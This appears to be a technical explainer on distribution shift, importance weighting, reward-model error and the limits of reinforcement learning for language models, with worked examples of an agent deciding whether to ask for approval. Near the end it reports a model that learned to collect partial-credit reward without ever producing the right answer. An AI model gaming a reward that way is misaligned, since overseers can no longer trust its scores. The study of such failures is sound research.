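The first factor corrects a shift in prompts. In the agent example, it gives each high-stakes request a weight of 50 and each routine one a weight of about 0.5. A filter can produce the same mix by keeping every high-stakes example and a random 1 in 99 routine examples, though this discards 98% of the data. Both methods work only if the source contains some high-stakes requests with the right response.

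Weighting prompts doesn't correct a shift in responses. If the employees always acted without asking, giving their high-stakes examples a weight of 50 trains the model more strongly on the wrong response. The second factor can correct the responses, but only if the source contains some good ones and someone judges which ones are good. If 10% of the employees asked before deleting anything, a filter can keep only those examples, or reweighting can count each of them ten times.

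Developers can correct both shifts with synthetic data, by writing high-stakes requests that the existing data lack and by replacing the employees' responses with better ones. The synthetic examples are then a new source domain, and the same bound applies between them and real use. If invented emergencies are easy to tell from real ones, a model may learn to ask only in the invented ones.

### Two worlds with the same data

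*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough by itself, even under covariate shift and with any number of labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. If only one of the two is small, then for any algorithm there is a task on which, with probability at least one half, the algorithm mislabels at least half of the target inputs. If both are small, ordinary training on the source data succeeds.

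The proof builds two worlds that produce the same data. In an example with the agent, all source requests arrive during office hours, when a supervisor is available and the right response is always to ask. Target requests arrive at night, when nobody answers. In world A, the agent should still ask and wait at night, but in world B it should act, because waiting would let the servers overheat. In both worlds, the developers have the same million daytime examples and the same million night-time prompts without responses.

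These data are identical in the two worlds. Covariate shift also holds in both, since no prompt has different correct responses in the source and the target. The trained agent's response to any night-time prompt is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

No reweighting can distinguish world A from world B. An example's weight depends on how common its prompt is in the source and in the target, and both frequencies are the same in A and B. The weighted loss is therefore the same too, so training produces the same model in both worlds. The same holds for filtering and any other procedure that uses only these data.

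Here the night-time prompts have zero probability in the source, so their weights are undefined. Giving them a tiny probability would define the weights but wouldn't solve the problem. If one source example in a million is a night-time prompt, a dataset of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing none.

The same two worlds illustrate both theorems. If the model can distinguish day from night, some rule is right in both settings, so λ is 0 in either world. But two rules can agree all day and disagree all night, so half the divergence is 1, its maximum. If the model can't distinguish day from night, the divergence is 0. Then λ is 0 in world A, where always asking is right, and 1 in world B, and we can't tell from the data which value applies.

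Covariate shift is an especially weak assumption for text. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both source and target, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so it helps little to know that identical prompts deserve identical responses, and a learner needs to know which different prompts deserve similar ones.

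*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings, most of those samples can be unlabeled target inputs, which for a deployed model would be logs of users' prompts. Without those assumptions, a million such prompts made no difference in the two worlds above.

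### When reweighting backfires

Reweighting can also make a model much worse than plain training would. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show this with a pair of tasks, which again have a version with the agent.

Suppose the urgency of requests in the source data is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The employees acted without asking on requests up to 0.85, asked first between 0.85 and 0.95, and acted without asking above 0.95 because there was no time to ask. The model can learn only a threshold, acting below it and asking above it. Plain training sets the threshold at 0.85, so the model asks on the most urgent 5% of requests, where the employees acted. If it always acted, it would differ from the employees on 10% of requests.

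The agent will face only the most urgent 5%. Reweighting gives those examples a weight of 20 and all others zero, so the model learns to act every time. If the agent should do what the employees did, its target error falls from 100% to zero. If it should ask, because the employees had an authority that it lacks, the error rises from zero to 100%. The training data, the unlabeled prompts and the divergence are the same in both cases, and λ is small in both (0.10 and 0.05).

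In the harmful case, the responses had shifted as well as the prompts, so matching the prompts made the model imitate the wrong people more closely in the situations that matter. Developers who upweight rare, high-stakes examples therefore need to check the responses in those examples.

### What a few target labels can do

A single night-time prompt with its correct response would be enough to tell world A from world B. In less tidy cases, developers need to decide how much a small number of target examples should count beside a large source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues study training that minimizes

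α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error)

and derive the α that gives the best guarantee. In their test on classifying the sentiment of text, intermediate values of α beat using only source data, using only target data, and weighting all examples equally.

The best α depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) restates the rule in terms of the VC dimension, the number of examples of each kind, and a total distance A, which is roughly half the divergence plus λ. With a VC dimension of 100, 100,000 source examples and 1,000 target examples, the rule gives α ≈ 0.04 if A is 0.1, so each target example counts about 4.5 times as much as a source example. If A is 0.5, the best α is 1, which means dropping the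 source data. At that distance, 400 target examples are enough for the source data to weaken the guarantee.

### A reward model is trained on other data too

These limits also apply to a learned reward. A reward model is a classifier that takes a prompt with two responses and predicts which response annotators prefer. It is trained on the outputs of earlier models and then scores the outputs of a language model that keeps changing. Its error on the current outputs is at most its error on the annotated comparisons, plus half the divergence between old and new outputs, plus λ. The divergence tends to grow as reinforcement learning moves the language model away from its starting point.

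Annotators' choices also fail to distinguish the two worlds if they never compared responses to night-time requests, because those choices fit both a reward for asking and a reward for acting. The reward model will still score each response, and reinforcement learning will raise that score whichever world is real. To find out which reward is correct, annotators have to judge night-time responses, and developers could also use those judgments to select or write training examples. An exact checker avoids this kind of error because it tests each output directly instead of extrapolating from past verdicts, though its developers still have to choose the right test.

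Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound for this reward shift. Let e(x, y) be the learned reward minus the true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let w be the probability of a prompt and response under the current model and its prompts, divided by their probability in the reward model's training data. The average of e over current outputs equals the average of w · e over the training data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

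|average error on current outputs| ≤ C · √(average of e² on the training data)

where C is the square root of the average of w² on the training data. C equals 1 if the outputs haven't changed and grows as the model moves toward outputs that annotators rarely saw.

In the birthday case, training raised the share of "I don't know" from 2% to 90%. If the reward model learned from outputs like those of the starting model, C is about 6.4. A typical error of 0.05 in the training data then allows an average error of up to 0.32 on the new outputs. An error this large can occur if the reward model scores dates perfectly but overrates "I don't know" by 0.35. Its typical error is then 0.05 at the start, when that answer is rare, and its average error is 0.32 at the end.

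Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for the shift in prompts and a factor for the shift in the model's responses. If high-stakes requests make up 1% of the annotated prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 5. Multiplying it by a response factor of 6.4 would raise the limit on the error to 1.6, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

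Drawing more prompts or responses for reinforcement learning doesn't shrink this term. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers can instead fit the reward model better or collect comparisons closer to what the current model produces. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much either step would help in practice.

The bound depends on the model's final distribution, regardless of the training method. Suppose developers use the reward model as a filter, keep a fraction f of the starting model's samples, and train a model that reproduces the kept samples exactly. Then C is 1/√f, or about 2.2 if they keep a fifth of the samples and 6.3 if they keep one in 40. Choosing f for a single round of filtering therefore caps C in advance. Reinforcement learning that reached the same final distribution with the same reward model would have the same C.

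### Making old and new outputs look alike

Developers could try to lower the divergence directly with domain-adversarial training, which trains two networks against each other. The first turns inputs into features that a classifier uses to predict the labels, and the second uses those features to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. The features are "domain-invariant" when the second network can't distinguish the two. A reward model trained this way would score new outputs by features that they share with the annotated ones.

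*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) notes that supporters often justify the approach by saying that it minimizes two of the three terms in the bound. The training can increase the remaining term, λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are labeled 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are labeled 1 in the lower half. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes on either set.

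Now suppose we add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their features match perfectly. But the source and target labels are now opposite at every point, so any classifier's source and target errors add to 1. Matching the features raised λ from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another small example in which such training reaches its best possible score while the target error is arbitrarily bad.

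Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfectly matched features force some error whenever one label is more common in the target than in the source. For example, if an agent with such features should ask a question on 1% of source requests and 50% of target requests, its source and target errors must add up to at least 0.14. Their experiments used three digit-image datasets that differed in how common each digit was. Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving.

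That minimum error disappears for a reward model that compares pairs of responses in random order, because "the first is better" is then right half the time in both source and target. The first example still applies, because its labels are also evenly split. Suppose confident answers were usually right in the annotated data, but the current model has learned to sound confident when it is wrong. Features that make the old and new answers look alike could then hide the difference that the reward model needs to detect.

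### Where the translation to language models breaks down

The bounds apply to classifiers with a loss of 0 or 1. Redko and colleagues cover extensions to other losses, but the closest analogue of the three-term bound needs a loss that is bounded and symmetric and that satisfies the triangle inequality. The cross-entropy loss used in fine-tuning has none of these properties in general. Developers can apply the bound to whether an agent asks for approval, but not directly to the probability the agent assigns to a whole response.

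Large networks also make the bound loose. For almost any two datasets, a flexible class contains a classifier that can separate them, and Redko and colleagues illustrate that the divergence between the same datasets can be very different for linear and nonlinear classifiers. If a language model can reliably tell old prompts from new ones, half the divergence can be close to 1. The bound then allows a target error of nearly 100%, even if the model does well on the new prompts.

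Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, which depends on the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of one million, developers would need about 670 million prompts from each distribution just to bring that term down to 1. Zhao (2026) similarly notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that uniform convergence bounds, the broader family of guarantees that hold for a whole class of models at once, can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

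A large upper bound therefore doesn't predict failure, and neither do the impossibility theorems, which show only that every algorithm does badly on some task. A pretrained model has also been trained on far more than its fine-tuning examples. If its pretraining data includes many accounts of night-time emergencies, as it may, those accounts are part of the relevant source.

The bound can't predict which way a model will generalize, because it holds for every classifier in the class. Two networks might both ask for approval in every daytime example, but at night one might still ask and the other act without asking. They have the same source error, the same divergence and the same λ, so the bound gives both the same guarantee.

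## When do the importance weights blow up?

Reweighting can fail even if the source covers the whole target and developers know the exact weight of every example. The weights may be so uneven that a few examples determine almost all of the loss. The trained model then depends on which high-weight examples happened to be in the dataset.

### Correct on average but noisy

Weighting each source example by w(y) = q(y)/p(y) turns the average source loss into the average target loss, but only if the source can produce every output that the target can. If 10% of the target's probability lies on outputs that the source never produces, the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and training ignores the model's loss on those outputs.

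With full support, the weighted loss is unbiased, which means that its average over many possible datasets equals the target loss. Developers have only one dataset, though, so they also need the variance. For n independent examples, with L(y) as the model's loss on output y and R as the target loss, it is

(Σ p(y) w(y)² L(y)² − R²) / n

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the importance-weighted average loss over n samples is at most the mean squared weight divided by n. The mean squared weight, Σ p(y) w(y)², has no upper limit. It equals C², where C is the factor that limited a reward model's error on new outputs. Because the weights average 1, their variance is the mean squared weight minus 1.

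The logarithm of the mean squared weight is the Rényi divergence of order 2:

D₂(q ‖ p) = log Σ q(y)² / p(y)

D₂ is the log of the average weight over the target, while KL(q ‖ p) is the average of the log weight. Taking logs before averaging shrinks the largest weights, so the KL divergence is never larger than D₂ and is much less sensitive to a few enormous weights.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians often describe uneven weights by the effective sample size:

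(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are the same and 1 when a single example has all the weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) shows that as n grows, the effective sample size divided by n approaches 1 divided by the mean squared weight.

The first three rows of the table use the four outputs A to D, and the fourth uses the birthday case. The last row uses a bell curve (a Gaussian with standard deviation 1), and its target is the same curve moved three standard deviations to the right.

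| Target | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Effective share of the data | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 1 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 38% | 1.7 |
| Tilt, β = 1/2 | 13 | 8.9 | 11% | 5.2 |
| Filter, reward ≥ 2 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| "I don't know" from 2% to 90% | 45 | 40.5 | 2.5% | 24 |
| Gaussian shifted by 3 | no limit | 8,100 | 0.01% | 90 |

It takes about 40 source examples to match one from the target in the birthday case, and about 8,100 for the shifted Gaussian.

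The filter compares better with the tilt when judged by effective share than by KL divergence. The filter and a tilt with β of about 0.69 both have an effective share of 20%, but the filter's mean reward is 2.25 and the tilt's is 2.18. The filter moves further from the base model (a KL divergence of 1.61 against 1.04), but it gives equal weight to everything it keeps. Developers who are short of data therefore have a reason to filter that doesn't apply to those who mainly want to stay close to the base model.

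### A guarantee that weakens with the mean squared weight

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), turned this variance into a guarantee for learning. Suppose training chooses among a finite number K of models, each with losses between 0 and 1, and no weight exceeds M. Write d₂ for the mean squared weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

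target loss ≤ weighted loss on the data + 2Mc/(3n) + √(2 d₂ c / n), where c = log K + log(1/δ)

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to each model in turn. This inequality limits how far an average of independent terms can be from its expected value, given the terms' variance and largest value.

With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two extra terms add up to 0.045 if all weights are 1, and to 0.31 with the weights from the birthday case. You would need about 40 times as much data to bring the square-root term back to its unweighted size.

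Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the Rényi term reflects a real difficulty. If one of the models is always wrong, then with some small fixed probability the weighted loss of some model differs from its target loss by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)).

For many pairs of distributions, the importance weights have no upper limit, even when the distributions are almost identical. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two Gaussians whose means differ by 0.05. The weight grows without limit as x increases, but it reaches 2 only nearly 14 standard deviations from the mean, and the mean squared weight is only 1.0025. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound that needs only a finite mean squared weight. Its error term is proportional to the square root of the mean squared weight and shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8) instead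 of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes more than six times as much data instead of four times.

Even the mean squared weight can be infinite. For Gaussians, this happens when the source's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this threshold on a two-dimensional classification task. When the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target, the classifier learned the task fairly quickly with importance weighting. At 0.3 times the width, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. A narrow source produces few examples from the target's tails, and each of them gets a huge weight. A source broader than the target is therefore much safer than a narrower one.

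### How many samples are enough?

The variance overstates the difficulty in many cases. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that about exp(KL(q ‖ p)) samples are necessary and sufficient for a weighted average to be close to its true value with high probability. More exactly, let s be the typical spread of the log weight over the target. A sample larger than exp(KL) by a factor of order exp(s) is enough. If the sample is smaller than exp(KL) by such a factor, even the average weight, which should be 1, will probably be wrong.

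For the Gaussian shifted by 3, the weight of a draw x is exp(3x − 4.5). A typical target draw is near 3, where the weight is about 90, or exp(KL). The mean squared weight is 90 times larger because the weight rises twentyfold with each unit of x. Most of the mean square comes from draws near 6, where the weight is around 730,000. Only about one source draw in a billion is above 6, so almost no real dataset contains one. The variance includes this very rare, very large error, whereas Chatterjee and Diaconis ask how large the error usually is.

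Ninety samples would still be too few in this example, because only one source draw in 90 exceeds 2.3 and about three quarters of the target lies above that point. The spread s is 3 here, so the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 20 in either direction. The threshold becomes sharper relative to the KL divergence for outcomes with many independent parts, because the divergence grows with the number of parts and s only with its square root. For 100 coin flips with a fair source coin and a target coin that lands heads 70% of the time, exp(KL) is about 3,700 and the mean squared weight is about 2.8 million.

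The right count depends on what developers want to estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that the larger count is necessary if the weighted sample has to be accurate for every quantity with a finite mean square over the source. One of these is the average weight over the target, which depends more heavily on extreme draws than the average of a loss between 0 and 1 does. The two counts are equal for a filter, since every example it keeps has the same weight. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) found that they grow at the same rate for two methods of estimating the probability of rare events.

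The number of samples needed must be calculated separately for rare outputs. If a behavior appears in one of every 10,000 source outputs and all its instances have the same weight, estimating its frequency under the target takes about 10,000 samples, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis's result for rare events.

The KL divergence in this result is measured from the new distribution to the base distribution, the same direction as the penalty in RLHF. Suppose reinforcement learning moves a model's responses to one prompt by a KL divergence of 10. Reweighting the base model's samples to recover the new distribution would take on the order of exp(10), or 22,000, samples for that prompt. At a divergence of 20, it would take nearly 500 million. A trained network also learns from similar prompts, so a whole dataset would need fewer samples per prompt than this. But the number needed still grows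 exponentially with the divergence, whereas reinforcement learning can draw new samples from the improved model.

### Small differences per token

The weight of a text is the product of its tokens' ratios, where each ratio is the target's probability for the token divided by the source's. If every ratio is 1.05, a 200-token text has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a 400-token text has a weight of about 300 million. If these ratios are typical of the target's outputs, exp(KL) is just as large. So even when two authors' word choices barely differ, reweighting long texts by one may not reproduce the distribution of the other's.

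Length matters less if the target is a reward tilt. The weight for the whole response is then exp(r/β)/Z, which can't exceed exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward, however long the response is. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A mild tilt of a model's own samples is thus a much easier target than the style of a different writer.

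### Why a dataset can hide the problem

Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the examples they have, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the examples with the largest weights are missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a simple case. The source gives every number from 1 to N equal probability. The target gives N slightly more than half the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. Every number except N then has a weight of 1/2, while N has a weight of about N/2.

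If N is a million, a sample of 10,000 numbers has a 99% chance of not containing N. When N is missing, all the weights are equal, so the estimated effective sample size is the full 10,000, even though the sample misses half of the target. The true effective share is about four in a million. Only information from outside the sample, such as a few examples from the target, would reveal the gap.

Estimating the variance from the sample has a similar fault. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance is very likely to fall below it, and that this size doesn't depend on how far apart source and target are. They suggest checking whether the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. This check worked much better in their coin example, but they note that it also fails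 in the example with N.

### Clipping, smoothing and filtering

The usual remedies make the weights more even by changing the target. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit itself. If developers clip weights at 10 in the birthday case, the weight of "I don't know" falls from 45 to 10, and its share of the training target after normalization falls from 90% to 67%. The effective share of the data rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. Because there are only two possible outputs, this clipping has exactly the same effect as raising β from 0.16 to 0.22, which moves the target closer to the original data.

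Clipping helps most when the largest weights are estimation errors. In a two-dimensional task where Cortes and colleagues knew the true weights, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights. The results then got worse, because those weights belonged to examples that were important under the target distribution.

Cortes and colleagues had more success with smoothing. They sorted the examples by weight into groups and gave every example the average weight of its group. One example per group gives full importance weighting, and a single group gives ordinary training. They chose the number of groups by testing on held-out data, and the model learned faster than with the full weights. In their theory, smoothing trades off two terms in a bound on the error: a bias that grows with the difference between the true and smoothed weights, and a term that grows with the mean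 square of the smoothed weights.

Normalizing the weights to sum to one is also common, but it doesn't make them more even. Cortes and colleagues note that it introduces some bias and that the largest weight can still outweigh all the others combined.

A filter that keeps the best fraction f of the examples limits every weight to 1/f. The effective share of the data is then exactly f, so developers know in advance how much they will lose. The limit also restricts how far a bad judge can move the model in one round. But the filter ignores differences in reward among the kept examples, and it can't move the target further from the source than a KL divergence of log(1/f), which is 2.3 nats if it keeps a tenth of the examples.

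Rejection sampling, in von Neumann's original sense, filters examples at random to produce an exact, unweighted sample from the target. It keeps an example of weight w with probability w/M, where M is the largest weight. (RLHF practitioners use the same name for keeping a model's best responses.) On average it keeps one in every M examples, so about 22 of 1,000 would remain in the birthday case, slightly fewer than the effective sample size of 25.

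### Weighting whole documents or domains

Developers can also assign weights to larger units, such as whole documents or entire domains like mathematics and computer code. Giving a document a single weight avoids multiplying the ratios of its tokens. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides reweighting research into methods that weight single samples and methods that weight domains.

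A domain's weight is the average weight of the examples in it, and replacing weights by averages never increases their mean square. Maia Polo and Vicente prove more generally that describing the examples by fewer features never lowers the effective share of the data. If C and D form one domain and A and B another, matching the domain shares of the tilt at β = 1/2 gives an effective share of 24% instead of 11%. But domain weights can't change the mix within a domain, such as the ratio of good proofs to bad ones in mathematics, so C still outnumbers D by 3 to 1, as in the source, and the mean reward is 2.09 instead of 2.55.

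Large domain weights also force training to repeat examples when a domain runs out of data. *XDoGE* (2025), a paper on training models in several languages, notes that a language's data must appear several times if its weight exceeds its share of the corpus. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) also repeats examples from domains that are too small. When it tested its method on the Tülu 3 collection, about half of the original data was mathematics, and the method moved some of that weight to other domains because more mathematics brought diminishing returns.

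The right domain weights are also hard to determine. For scientific preprints in the Pile, a large public corpus, *Chameleon* (2025) lists a share of 13.4% chosen by people and shares between 0.1% and 6.1% from four automatic methods. These shares differ partly because the goals differ, and noise may also contribute. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining typically processes each sample only once, so the losses that guide an automatic method fluctuate and the weights can oscillate.

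### When a network outgrows its weights

Besides being too uneven, importance weights can stop having any effect in large networks. Under covariate shift this can be harmless, because the same rule is correct for both source and target, and a flexible enough model can learn it from unweighted data. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a family of flexible models, unweighted training still reaches the right answer if the mean squared weight is finite, though more slowly than weighted training.

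In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weights no longer had an effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed about a test image, about the same as the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

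The reason lies in the loss. Let the margin m be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. For a confidently correct answer, the cross-entropy loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w turns it into

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all the margins, so the fixed 5.5 matters less and less as they grow.

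Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton trained on fewer images of one class, the network kept favoring the other, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't correct this. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' influence because it stops the margins from growing forever. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not have this effect.

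Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, the weights change only how fast it approaches the final boundary. If it can't, the weights determine where the solution lies on the part of the data it can't separate. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the first result to very wide networks and to weights that change during training. They also found that regularization makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

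### Does this happen to language models?

These proofs assume that the model fits the training data perfectly and that training runs for a very long time. Pretraining on text usually meets neither condition. A passage can continue in many ways, so a model that sees most passages about once can't give every actual next token a probability near 1.

Suppose a dataset contains the same request four times, with the response "act" in three cases and "ask" in one. No model can fit all four exactly. With equal weights, the best model asks 25% of the time. If the "ask" example has a weight of 3, the best model asks 50% of the time, however long training lasts. A reward tilt likewise changes how often the model gives each of several possible responses to the same prompt.

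Now suppose each of the four requests includes a different customer's name. A large network can memorize which name goes with which response, and after enough passes the weight stops mattering. Randomness in the true responses doesn't prevent this if the network can still fit its training examples. Byrd and Lipton confirmed this by flipping 5% of the labels in each class. The network memorized the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect in the end.

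The danger is therefore greatest in fine-tuning with many passes over a small dataset, though even there it may take a while to appear. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs it labeled as paraphrases took over 100 passes to settle.

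*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that weights matter in pretraining. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for each token of mathematics. After an initial phase, they doubled the weight of the mathematics loss in one run and left it unchanged in another. The run with the doubled weight scored 38.59% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 27.67% for the other run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 32.27% compared with 31.40%, a small difference for single runs. These weights are very mild, with an effective share of 92%.

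The effect didn't fade with longer training. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that adjusts each domain's weight during training in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss. With code added to the mixture, the rule raised the average score on five benchmarks by 5.90 points at 120 billion tokens and by 7.84 points at 240 billion.

The results also show that weighting a domain differs from sampling it more often. Both change the average training step in the same direction, but extra weight makes the model learn more from each example instead of showing it more examples. At mixtures of 7:1 and 3:1, doubling the mathematics weight improved both the mathematics and knowledge scores. Larger weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the knowledge score.

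## Can reinforcement learning reach behavior that selecting data cannot?

Filters and weights work only on examples that already exist. Reinforcement learning trains on new examples, but these are sampled from the model, so if the model almost never produces an output, reinforcement learning will rarely find it either. The two approaches can lead to different behavior only after training has changed the model and developers sample from it again.

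### How many attempts does a rare output take?

Best-of-N improves a model's output without any training: developers draw N outputs and keep the one that scores highest. If each output succeeds with probability p and the judge recognizes success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 100 samples have a 63% chance of containing at least one success, and about 460 samples are needed to raise that chance to 99%. If p is one in a million, reaching 99% takes about 4.6 million samples. When an exact checker judges the samples, researchers call the chance of at least one success in N samples pass@N (or pass@k) and use it to measure what a model can do with many attempts.

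Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, extend this calculation to a whole target distribution. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability, under the target q, of an output with q(y)/base(y) ≥ N

The ratio is the importance weight, so the profile is the share of the target that the base model underproduces by a factor of N or more. In the birthday case, "I don't know" makes up 90% of the target and has a weight of 45, so Cov_N is 0.90 for every N up to 45 and zero above that.

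Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_N is small, best-of-N with a few times N samples does nearly as well as the target on any task with a 0/1 reward. To see why, suppose we draw that many outputs from the base model and keep each one with probability w/N, where w is its weight, or with certainty if w exceeds N. We will very likely keep at least one, and the kept outputs follow the target except for a share of at most Cov_N. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring output from the same draws, so it scores at least as high as any output we kept.

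A small Cov_N is also necessary for best-of-N to succeed on every task. Suppose only outputs with a weight of at least N earn a reward. The target produces them with probability Cov_N, and the base model with probability at most Cov_N/N. A batch of N/2 samples from the base model then contains a rewarded output with probability at most Cov_N/2, so best-of-N earns at most half the target's reward.

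The KL divergence is a worse guide than the coverage profile because it averages the log weight over all outputs and tends to grow with their length. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through graphs. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the examples and the opposite rule in the other 10%, but the networks couldn't learn to tell which rule applied. The KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage improved at first and then got worse as the networks increasingly neglected the rarer rule.

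### A batch without a success

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which most reinforcement learning methods for language models descend, moves the parameters in the direction

average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y) over the sampled outputs

If the reward is 0 or 1 and no sample succeeds, every term is zero and the model learns nothing about the task. GRPO, a popular descendant, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that this doesn't help when a whole group fails, because every reward then equals the average. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups fail completely. If the success rate is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success.

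A filter would keep nothing from those groups either. Cai and colleagues addressed this problem with demonstrations, which can supply solutions the model doesn't sample. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then ran reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

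More deliberate exploration doesn't fully remove the dependence on coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show that for a simplified class of language models, any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least on the order of the largest importance weight of the KL-penalized optimum. Choosing carefully which samples to judge can greatly reduce the number of reward judgments, but the algorithm still has to generate the samples.

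### Changing the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence by changing how often a model succeeded before reinforcement learning began. One task was to produce an exact movie quote about a box of chocolates, and the other was to solve one problem from the 2025 AIME. They used fine-tuning to raise the starting probability of success in some copies of each model and lower it in others.

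They also compared two kinds of reward. The first depended only on success, apart from a penalty for rambling in the quote task. The second gave partial credit. For the quote, the output earned more credit the fewer character edits it needed to match the target. For the math problem, a language model checked whether the solution had reached each of five milestones.

| Task and model | Before | After, success reward | After, partial credit |
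|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Math, same model, suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The clearest evidence for coverage comes from Qwen3-8B, because the same model failed completely when it started at 0.00% and succeeded every time when it started at 42.8%. But other factors matter too. With the success reward, a starting probability of 3.5% was enough for the quote, while 3.9% led to only 10.2% on the math problem.

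Clay and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that partial credit can teach behavior the base model has almost no chance of producing. The quote model that gained most from partial credit already succeeded about once in 200 attempts and the math model once in 26, so best-of-N would have reached 99% success with about 960 samples for the quote model and 120 for the math model. No model that started at 0.00% ever succeeded. The suppressed math model learned to earn an average partial-credit reward of about 0.6 without ever giving the right answer, 117. A solution earns 0.6 for reaching all five milestones or for the near miss 118, so the model may have learned to collect everything except the final reward.

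### Six steps of one in ten

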